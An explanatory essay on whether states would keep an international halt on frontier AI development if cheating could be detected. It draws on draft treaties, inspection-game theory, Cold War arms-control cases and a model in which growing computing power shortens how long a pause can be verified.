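# Would States Obey an International AI Halt if Cheating Could Be Detected?

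## What an AI halt would require and why detection matters

An international AI halt is an agreement between states to stop advancing the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems for a time. Its proponents mostly fear that somebody will build superintelligence, AI that beats the best humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. Many also think that a state that built it first and kept control of it would gain enormous power over its rivals. That makes it tempting for a government to sign, watch its rival stop, and carry on in secret. The question is whether a state would comply if it knew that its rivals would catch it cheating.

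Detecting a violation of an AI halt doesn't stop it, and a state might cheat openly if it expected the other side to do nothing or to act too late. Still, a common answer is that states would obey if cheating could be detected, more or less by definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a version of this answer in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. He said the United States and China don't trust each other, so they might cheat if they can't verify compliance, but if they can, neither can cheat without the other noticing. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how the other side would respond.

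### What the parties would give up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training runs, chips and research.

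Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers through a vast series of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, so the draft bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to any further training of models that predate the treaty. The main cap is deliberately low, at about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

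A cap on training computation is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip) and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits and is low enough that a cluster below it can't do much that matters. At half their full speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

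Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in four years, which 16 chips could perform in roughly nine days. Their draft agreement therefore also bans research that would allow general-purpose AI to be trained with much less computation or across unmonitored sites, as well as research that would improve AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track who employs them and be stationed in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people using ordinary hardware and a very different approach to AI would be much harder to find than a large project.

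To catch what the registers miss, the draft relies on national technical means (such as a state's own satellites and signals intelligence), whistleblowers (who would get asylum), and challenge inspections of suspect sites. A country must open a site within 24 hours of a call for inspection, up to 20 times a year. But the call must come from an Executive Council that decides by consensus and whose initial members are the United States and China, so each of the two countries that matter most could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries independent verification programmes with full access to the coalition's data.

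Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a looser halt. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as both a recommendation and a year-by-year scenario in which a US-Chinese deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, sets out the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. All new training stops for a while at the start, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. It then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, with AI at about the level of the best human experts, and spend the years to about 2040 on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue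 the goals people intend. If alignment is still unsolved by then, Rodriguez and Cox note, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

Plan A publishes research that the MIRI draft would restrict. Everything that happens in the training data centres goes on public record, while customers' ordinary use of AI stays private. This makes cheating at a declared site hard to hide, but a covert project (a hidden programme run by a state that is party to the deal) could also read the newest algorithms.

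Plan A would also penalise both countries if the deal collapsed. America's new data centres would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, each within easy reach of the rival's forces, so that the computing power built up under the deal would not survive. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Neither scheme has been put into practice. As of autumn 2026, no halt is in force and no binding agreement limits AI development in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In the Plan A scenario, the deal comes only after AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. Because there is no record of compliance or cheating to study, the evidence has to come from models, older treaties and experiments.

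### Why a state might cheat

Game theorists call the underlying problem a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that have signed a halt can each comply or run a covert project, and neither can see what the other has chosen. Suppose each state would most like to cheat while its rival complies, followed by both complying, then a race in which both cheat, and last of all complying while its rival cheats. Each state then does better by cheating whatever its rival does, because cheating gains it a lead over a rival that complies and keeps it from falling behind one that cheats. Both therefore cheat, and they end up in a race that both like less than the halt they signed.

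Detection matters because the argument assumes that neither state can see the other's choice. If a rival can see the cheating and restart its own programme, no state can cheat alone for long. A state considering cheating must then weigh a short lead, followed by a race or something worse, against keeping the halt. Which is better depends on how large the lead would be and how bad the consequences would be, and simple models of inspection express this as a formula.

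Scher and colleagues would reject this ranking of outcomes. In their view, a race to superintelligence is "lose-lose" because the winner cannot control what it builds, and the incentive to defect is an illusion. If both governments firmly believed this, neither would want to win the race and there would be no dilemma. Detection would still be useful for reassuring each government that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues expect that a government that suspects its rival of running a covert project will have to weigh the danger of letting that project finish against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

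Detection and fear of the technology can partly substitute for each other in keeping a halt stable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered what would happen if researchers found an algorithm so efficient that either government could run superintelligent AI without the other knowing. The deal would then hold only if each side was so convinced of the danger that it held back while knowing that the other might not. The commenter thought this possible but "a significantly higher bar" than a deal needs while cheating is still visible. A government that is only half persuaded of the danger, which seems the more likely kind, needs stronger detection.

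### From detection to deterrence

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The report deliberately excludes enforcement. People often use "verification" more loosely, to cover the whole process from noticing something suspicious in a satellite photograph to punishing the violator. That process has several steps, any of which can fail while the others work.

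*Somebody has to find the violation.* A defector might reveal it, or the chip registers might contain discrepancies. The detection probability is the chance that someone finds the violation within a stated time, and most of the technical work on AI verification is about raising it.

*The other government has to decide what it has found.* An undeclared hall of chips could be a state programme or a company hiding from its own regulators, and a training run slightly over the cap could be a mistake. The MIRI draft settles part of this in advance by counting any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owners say it was for. The accused state gets 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But the Executive Council decides whether to formally find a violation, and the accused may again hold a veto there, so in practice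 Washington and Beijing would each have to reach their own verdict and act on it.

A state that detects cheating has to respond. Its options range from resuming its own development through sanctions to sabotage and force, all of which also hurt the state that uses them. Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, treats this as the most worrying weakness in Plan A. If the United States broke the deal, China could carry out the agreed destruction, in which case both countries would lose their data centres, or it could join the race and keep its own. Davidson points out that nuclear deterrence offers little reassurance, because fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from striking first, and fear of losing its own data centres would likewise stop China from destroying America's. The losses would also extend well beyond data centres, because a violator with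 intact chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. In the scenario's 2030s, that means losing most of the physical economy.

*The response has to hurt*, by which I mean only that it must leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

Destroying data centres may fail that test if the violator has already copied its models and algorithms elsewhere, as Forethought warns. A response can also deter by making the violation pointless. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in a limited number of known places, partly so that other states could disable them. A government that expects to lose its chips halfway through a secret training run has little reason to start one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, whereas deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards.

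*The violator must have expected all of this beforehand.* A government decides whether to cheat before anyone has detected anything, so deterrence depends on expected detection, the chance of discovery as that government judges it. A state that wrongly thinks its project is invisible will go ahead even if the inspection system is excellent. A poor system may still deter a state that overrates its rival's satellites. This is awkward for intelligence agencies, which prefer to hide how much they can see. Concealing a new way of finding data centres may help an agency catch more cheats, but fewer states will be deterred from cheating.

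Small doubts about each step between cheating and punishment add up. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its cheating would be discovered. If it is discovered, other states must then reach the right verdict, they must respond, and the response must hurt. If the government also puts each of these steps at 90 per cent, provided the earlier ones have happened, it expects to suffer for cheating about 66 per cent of the time. The figures are only an illustration, but they show how a state could believe detection is very good and still see a one-in-three chance of getting away with cheating.

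### Effective verification

Arms control officials faced the same problem during the Cold War. No inspection system was certain to catch every hidden missile, so in practice they had to ask how much a government could safely miss. American administrations of the 1970s spoke of "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration preferred "effective". Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, told the Senate during its 1988 hearings on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit of it.

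The standard allows small breaches but is strict about time. The MIRI draft similarly exempts clusters of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents. Negotiators have also limited bans to what they could observe. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because states had difficulty detecting them.

AI may differ most from missiles in its response window, the period between the start of a violation and the point at which no response can restore the other side's position. A missile force large enough to matter takes years to build. Under Plan A, the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 while the governments hold software back, and a state that quit the agreement could use all of that hardware. Nobody has measured how much extra computing power would speed up a runaway burst of AI progress, but the project estimates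 that ten times the computing power makes it about five times faster. From that estimate, Davidson calculates that a burst taking a year in 2030 would take a couple of weeks in 2033. Kokotajlo guessed on the Lawfare podcast that the speed-up is threefold for each tenfold increase, which works out to about five weeks.

The MIRI draft avoids much of this build-up because its council may limit chip production, but it too leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if those chips and the factories were destroyed, a violator might need a decade or more. They keep the chips because people want to use today's AI, and because they think monitoring can compensate for the shorter time a violator would need.

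Whether detection is timely therefore depends on how a state cheats. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project using the small share of chips that inspectors never found would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Inspectors who take a month to confirm their suspicions would be quick enough in that case, but too slow if a government seized its own declared data centres and needed only two weeks to reach that advantage.

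## Simple models of inspection and punishment

A government deciding whether to cheat on a halt has to weigh a known outcome against a gamble. If it complies, it gets C, the value to it of the halt. If it cheats and nobody finds out, it gets T, the value of a secret lead. If it cheats and its rival catches it, it gets P, which is whatever it keeps from the violation minus the harm done by the rival's response. Call p the chance of discovery as the government judges it. Cheating is then worth pP + (1 − p)T on average, and the government does at least as well by complying if

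C ≥ pP + (1 − p)T

Getting caught is presumably worse than getting away with it, so T is larger than P, and solving for p gives the compliance condition:

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what successful cheating gains over compliance, and the bottom is what discovery costs a cheat. Suppose compliance is worth 6, a secret lead 10 and discovery 2. The government gains 4 by cheating successfully and loses 8 if its rival finds out, so it complies if it puts the chance of discovery at 50 per cent or more. The units are arbitrary, because only the gaps between the numbers matter. Keeping compliance at 6 and changing the other two values gives these thresholds:

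| | Mild punishment (P = 2) | Harsh punishment (P = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret lead worth 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Secret lead worth 30 | 86% | 60% |

A harsh punishment can make up for poor detection, but it has to get harsher as T, the payoff from successful cheating, grows. The detection threshold is 50 per cent when being caught would leave the government as far below C as success would lift it above. If T is 30, this requires a punishment of −18. For any fixed punishment, the threshold approaches 100 per cent as T grows, and people who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance over every rival think T is enormous.

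The threshold also depends on the value of compliance, which falls if a government suspects that its rival is cheating. The halt might then be worth only 3 to that government, which would raise the threshold in the first example from 50 to 88 per cent. Good monitoring therefore makes a government more afraid of discovery and also reassures it that it isn't the only one complying.

Fear of the technology lowers T, the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose a secret lead is worth 10 to a state that keeps control of what it builds and −10 to one that doesn't. A one-in-five chance of losing control brings T down to 6, the same as the payoff from compliance, so the halt needs no detection. This is roughly what Scher and colleagues mean when they call the incentive to defect an illusion.

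### When the response fails or comes too late

The condition assumes that discovery always brings a response. If the rival responds only with probability q, and a violation that meets no response benefits the violator as much as an undetected one, then pq has to reach the threshold instead of p. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 50 per cent chance of a response, pq is 45 per cent, which is below a threshold of 50 per cent. Even perfect detection would only just reach that threshold. The four steps at 90 per cent each in the previous section's illustration gave about 66 per cent, which is enough for three of the four cases in the table, but not for a large prize with a mild punishment.

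Even a response that is certain to come may not deter cheating. If the rival discovers the violation when the violator's lead is nearly complete, the violator might still get 8, more than the 6 it would get by complying. The formula then gives a detection threshold of 200 per cent, which no inspectorate can reach. Whenever P exceeds C, a government will cheat even if it is sure to be caught.

So p should count only timely detection. If inspectors eventually find 95 per cent of covert projects, but find only 40 per cent of all covert projects early enough to act, p is 40 per cent. Slow projects are much easier to deter on this measure. If a secret programme needs ten years and runs a 20 per cent risk of discovery in each, its chance of being discovered before it finishes is 89 per cent. This assumes the years are independent, which is generous to the inspectors, since a site that has escaped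 notice once is probably well hidden. Inspectors would not get these repeated yearly chances if a state seized its declared data centres and needed only two weeks.

The probability p is the government's own estimate of its chance of being caught, so a true chance of 80 per cent won't deter a government that thinks the chance is 30 per cent. In the first example, that government will cheat, its rival will probably catch it, and the halt may collapse even though the inspectors did their job.

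### When the inspector chooses too

The value of p depends partly on how likely cheating seems, because whoever decides how many inspectors to send and where to point the satellites takes that into account. So far we have treated p as something a government estimates and then acts on. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat a thinking opponent as if it were the weather.

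Game theorists use inspection games to study the problem. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that it may have an interest in breaking. The field began with the arms control problems of the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

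Tsebelis modelled police and drivers as players in a game. When the police patrol, drivers slow down. The police would then rather not patrol, but if they stop, drivers speed again, which gives the police a reason to return. No fixed pair of choices is therefore stable. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone, is mixed. Each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

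The same game can model a halt. Suppose an inspection costs the inspecting state 1 unit and always finds any violation, while a missed violation does it 10 units of harm. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 10 per cent. If the other state stands to gain a lead worth 10 units and faces a mild punishment if caught, it cheats when the chance of an inspection is below 50 per cent. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects half the time and the other state cheats a tenth of the time.

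If the punishment becomes harsher, so that P falls from 2 to −10, the compliance threshold drops to 20 per cent and the inspector cuts inspections to match. Cheating stays at 10 per cent because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs. Tsebelis proved that in games like this, harsher penalties reduce inspection but do not change the rate of violation. Larger rewards for compliance have the same effect. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) includes in its statement of the paradox that the value of the lead does not affect the rate of cheating either. If the lead is worth 30 and the punishment is mild (P = 2), inspections rise to 86 per cent and cheating stays at 10 per cent.

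Changing the inspector's incentives does reduce cheating. If an inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1, the equilibrium rate of cheating halves to 5 per cent. On this reasoning, negotiators who want fewer violations should work on making monitoring cheaper before they argue about sanctions.

That would be surprising in real life, and Tsebelis had little direct evidence for it. He cited Nagin's 1978 review of research on crime, which found the data too poor to confirm that penalties deter. But such inconclusive evidence is compatible with almost any theory. Experimenters have since tested the prediction on human players.

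### When penalties matter after all

The result holds only if the penalty is already large enough to deter a state that expects an inspection. If P is above C, the state always cheats, as Tsebelis noted of weak economic sanctions. In the example, raising the penalty past that point would cut cheating from 100 per cent to 10, but further increases would not reduce it any more.

It also assumes that the inspector can't commit to a policy in advance. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reports an objection from the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, who thought it more realistic for the police to announce a policy and stick to it, even when drivers are behaving and patrols seem pointless. If the inspecting state commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time whatever happens, the other state never cheats. The inspector is also better off, with an average loss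 of about 0.5 from inspections, compared with 1 from inspections and missed violations together in the mixed equilibrium.

Penalties regain their usual effect in this version. An inspector whose staff can inspect only 30 per cent of the time can deter a state that faces the harsh punishment, but not one that faces the mild punishment.

Tsebelis claimed that his result survives when one side moves first, because police whose patrols have stopped all speeding will want to patrol less. But this applies only to police who are free to change their minds, and commitment removes that freedom. Game theorists call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. In the chapter *Inspector Leadership* of their 1996 book on verification, Avenhaus and Canty observe that inspected parties in practice behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

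A treaty can supply some of this commitment. The MIRI draft requires large clusters to be in monitored facilities whether or not anybody suspects their owners, so the inspecting state can't easily let its inspections decline. But a government can move satellites and spies to other targets after a few quiet years, and its rival may well expect it to do so.

Commitment is less effective when inspections can run out. In a game devised by Dresher, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. With one inspection for two months, an inspector who always inspects in the same month invites cheating in the other. If the violator would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from succeeding, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability one third. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014)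 extends this to repeated violations and finds that an inspector who commits to such a random schedule deters violations for as long as inspections remain. After that, nothing restrains the other side. Under the MIRI draft's yearly limit, a state that had just received its twentieth challenge inspection could expect no more inspections of its undeclared sites for the rest of the year.

Cheating on a halt also comes in degrees, whereas Tsebelis's driver either speeds or doesn't. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that penalties do affect violation if both sides can choose from a continuous range. Franckx studied an intermediate case, with several fixed levels of violation and an inspector who doesn't commit to a strategy in advance. Small changes in the fines didn't change the probability of each violation, as in the original game, but the fines determined which levels the violator might choose,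 and a large enough change could shift the violator to a different level. A halt might therefore reserve its heaviest penalties for the most dangerous breaches. Some states might still train a model slightly over the limit, but that is far less serious than secretly trying to build superintelligence.

### What inspectors learn besides

In all these games, inspections burden the inspector but harm the inspected state only if it is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this leaves out the main obstacle. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. In their view, fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state could always open its territory to show that it was complying.

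Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each round, the first state can secretly invest in arms at a cost of k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ, at which point everybody knows about it. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. W is what the first state gets once it has armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses first. Leaving aside a discount for the future, a deal can deter secret arming if

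[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λ(W − V) − k

The left side is the reward for compliance times the chance of forfeiting it, and the right side is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. Suppose, with made-up figures, that S is 6, W − V is 20 and k is 0.5. The watching state then needs to detect a secret programme 17 per cent of the time if the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round, and 67 per cent of the time if that chance is 25 per cent, so a state that can arm quickly has to accept much closer monitoring.

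Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring reveals nothing of military value except whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. Their result differs from the case above, in which certain detection came too late to deter, because in their model a state can arm no faster after breaking a deal than it could have without one. If its rival sees the breach at once, both sides are back where they would have been with no deal, which both like less than the deal. Plan A doesn't meet the assumption about arming speed, because computing power would keep growing under the deal, and a state that broke out could advance far faster than it could have at the start. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) bases its model of an AI pause on such growth, but leaves out the harm inspection can do to a state's security.

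Once that drawback is put back into the model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no level of inspection makes an agreement possible. The published model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman's online appendix shows that the main results hold when both can, as they could under a halt.

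### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. The first is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The organisation that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so anybody who investigated it thoroughly would learn how to get at him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that inspections would expose him in this way, and nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with the regime's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

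This is good evidence that a state may refuse inspection even when it is not currently cheating. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the security problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. That is harder to establish, because by their own account Iraq intended to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed limits on armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about one without sending inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with that, and the Allies had already made it work in defeated Germany. But Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty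 called the "bareness of the cupboard". If they had, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The Cold War cases come closest to an experiment, because the monitoring changed while the rivals stayed the same. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had improved enough to count missile silos. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and easier to hide, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

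The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and domestic politics and hostility also played a part in all of them. Still, officials in very different governments described this fear in private, when they had little reason to invent it.

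### Opening a data centre

Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but they say their trade-off is worse if the banned activity is small, quick, spread over many places or easily mistaken for civilian work, because inspection then has to be more intrusive. It is also worse if other secrets are kept in the same buildings, because inspection is then more dangerous to the inspected state.

A rival has a fair chance of noticing a large data centre and its power supply without anybody's permission, but it can't tell from a satellite photograph whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Verifying a halt that let existing chips keep running would therefore require some form of access to the machines, which may hold a company's trained models, its customers' data and perhaps work for the armed forces. An inspector who learned the layout and security arrangements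 would also be well placed to help steal the models or sabotage the site.

Plan A's open publication of training research solves part of this problem, since inspectors can't steal research that is already public. The plan also puts new data centres within the rival's reach, which makes punishment easier but also affects the security requirement. A government might be tempted to strike first if it could destroy the other side's computing power and save its own. The plan's defence against this is that both sides are equally exposed.

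Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspection to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why a government might not trust one. The missile treaty's sensor is perhaps a better precedent. The equivalent for AI would be a device that confirms a cluster has not been training a banned model and discloses nothing else about its work.

Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that Iran could not safely have accepted more monitoring. The United States and China might want a similar exemption for their military computing. This would lower the chance of detecting a violation, and would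 be tolerable only if the exempt sites had too little computing power for a state to break out.

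## A solved model of a pause between two rival states

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics preprint from November 2026, models a halt during which both countries' computing power keeps growing. Gan works out how much monitoring would deter a breakout, meaning a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time, and whether two governments would agree to pay for it. In the main example, they would do so for about 19 months, after which they would rather race.

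### A leader and a follower

The two countries in the model agree to stop for 36 months once AI can fully automate coding. One leads by six months and, at full speed, would need another 18 months to build AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every mental task. These inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone. The 18-month figure is an example from forecasters who say they are highly uncertain about it, so the model is a scenario rather than a prediction.

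A six-month lead takes a year to close because the follower gets much of its progress from the leader. It can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models and pick up the leader's algorithms, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower runs out of things to copy, leaving only its own slower research. If the follower's own research speed is constant, the time it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped is

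T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up imply that u is about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first. The fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81 per cent. Nobody has measured this share. It is simply what the assumed times require.

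The leader could therefore stop alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. In the simulation, doing so while continuing safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. A 12-month halt by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. But an agreed halt can last longer, and the simulated risk falls to 7 per cent with a 24-month halt and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month one. The figures for longer halts assume that whichever country finishes first then protects everyone from the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower has finished too, a 24-month halt leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

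### The four outcomes

Gan studies the decision to cheat with a separate game that has milder risks. Each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control afterwards at another 4, and would lose both in a catastrophe. If both states comply, or both race, each expects half the control. If one state breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets full control. The chance of catastrophe depends on how many states are advancing, and developing AI costs more than waiting.

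| Outcome for a state | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival waits | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the value of survival and control times the chance of surviving, minus the cost. A breakout, for example, is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, both states race and each gets 1.0.

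The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two states race. If it accepts, each state pays its share of the cost and then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or advance in secret. Each month, the monitoring has some chance of exposing a secret programme. If this happens before the violator has caught up, the other state can restart its own programme, which puts both back in the race. Later exposure doesn't help the other state, and the violator keeps its payoff of 3.2.

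### When the halt holds

A threat to restart development is credible only if a state that has caught its rival cheating would rather restart than wait. By then it has already paid for the monitoring, so it compares a race, worth 1.0, with waiting, worth 0.6. In Gan's terms, the control it recovers, weighted by its chance of surviving to use it, must exceed the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else it values. Here the weighted control is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the cost and added risk total 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the threat is credible, though not by a wide margin.

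A follower that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the leader finds out in time, so cheating is worthwhile only if success is more than about twice as likely as discovery. With the race as the punishment, the compliance condition from the previous section puts the threshold chance of discovery at (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.

That takes surprisingly little monitoring. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, and a system that takes 31 months on average to expose a secret programme has a 32 per cent chance of exposing it in that time.

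The last condition is that both governments accept the cost of monitoring. Complying is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan sets the price of monitoring so that the minimum needed to deter cheating costs each state about 0.86, more than half of that gain. Both accept, and each ends up with a payoff of 1.64.

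A 32 per cent chance of detection deters the follower only because the follower has done the same calculation and reached the same answer. If it cheats anyway, perhaps because it values control more than the leader supposed, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time. A cautious leader would presumably want better odds. Reducing the chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost to each state of about 5.2, which is more than the halt's whole value of 1.5. Even spending the full 1.5 would catch only 49 per cent of breakouts in time. The halt in this example therefore depends on deterrence, and the monitoring would offer poor protection if deterrence failed.

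### Why the agreement has a clock

During the halt, neither country's AI advances, but each country's computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has to make the same amount of progress but has more computing power to do it with.

| Months into the halt | Months the follower needs to catch up | Slowest monitoring that deters (average months to a finding) | Payoff after paying for it |
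|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The required chance of detection stays at 32 per cent throughout, but monitoring costs more as the time available to achieve it shrinks. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, and the cost of monitoring equals the 1.5 that each state gains from the halt. At month 24, the two states could still deter each other, but the cost of monitoring would leave them with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 they would get from a race.

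A fixed standard for inspectors would fail in the same way. Suppose the treaty required them to find any breakout within a year, which sounds adequate at the start. A follower that began cheating in month 12 would draw level after 8.61 months, so inspectors who found the programme after ten months would have met the standard but been too late. Comparing the two countries' visible AI would give no warning, because the visible gap wouldn't have changed.

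How long the halt can last depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every three months instead of every six, the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Recent growth has been slower than Gan assumes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time for newly sold capacity at nine months. On those figures, the halt would last somewhat longer. However, Plan A's hundredfold growth in three years is a little faster than the model's.

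In the model, only growth in the stock of chips shortens the catch-up time, so a halt that also froze that stock, as the MIRI draft would allow, would keep the catch-up time from getting shorter.

### Moving the date

The cost of monitoring and the time a state takes to restart after learning that its rival has cheated each matter at least as much as the growth of computing power. The table shows the last month in which both states would accept the halt.

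| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

(The figure of 31.8 is a limit of the model. After that, less of the 36-month halt remains than the follower would need to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule anyway.)

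In the main example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the halt by about four months. Time that a government spends deciding whether a finding is real, or persuading its allies, would have the same effect. A two-month argument over an ambiguous satellite photograph seems quite plausible.

The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower down. At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It would need 13.5 months if its own research were 25 per cent slower, or 14.9 months if diffusion were half as fast. Gan uses slower research to represent restrictions on hardware and slower diffusion to represent better security around algorithms, but does not estimate what either would cost.

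This is awkward for Plan A, because a covert project could copy the training research that the plan makes public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing companies and finds that publication can remove the reason to race, because a company that must publish every finding immediately can't get ahead. The result holds only if everybody publishes, and a covert project would read its rivals' findings and keep its own secret.

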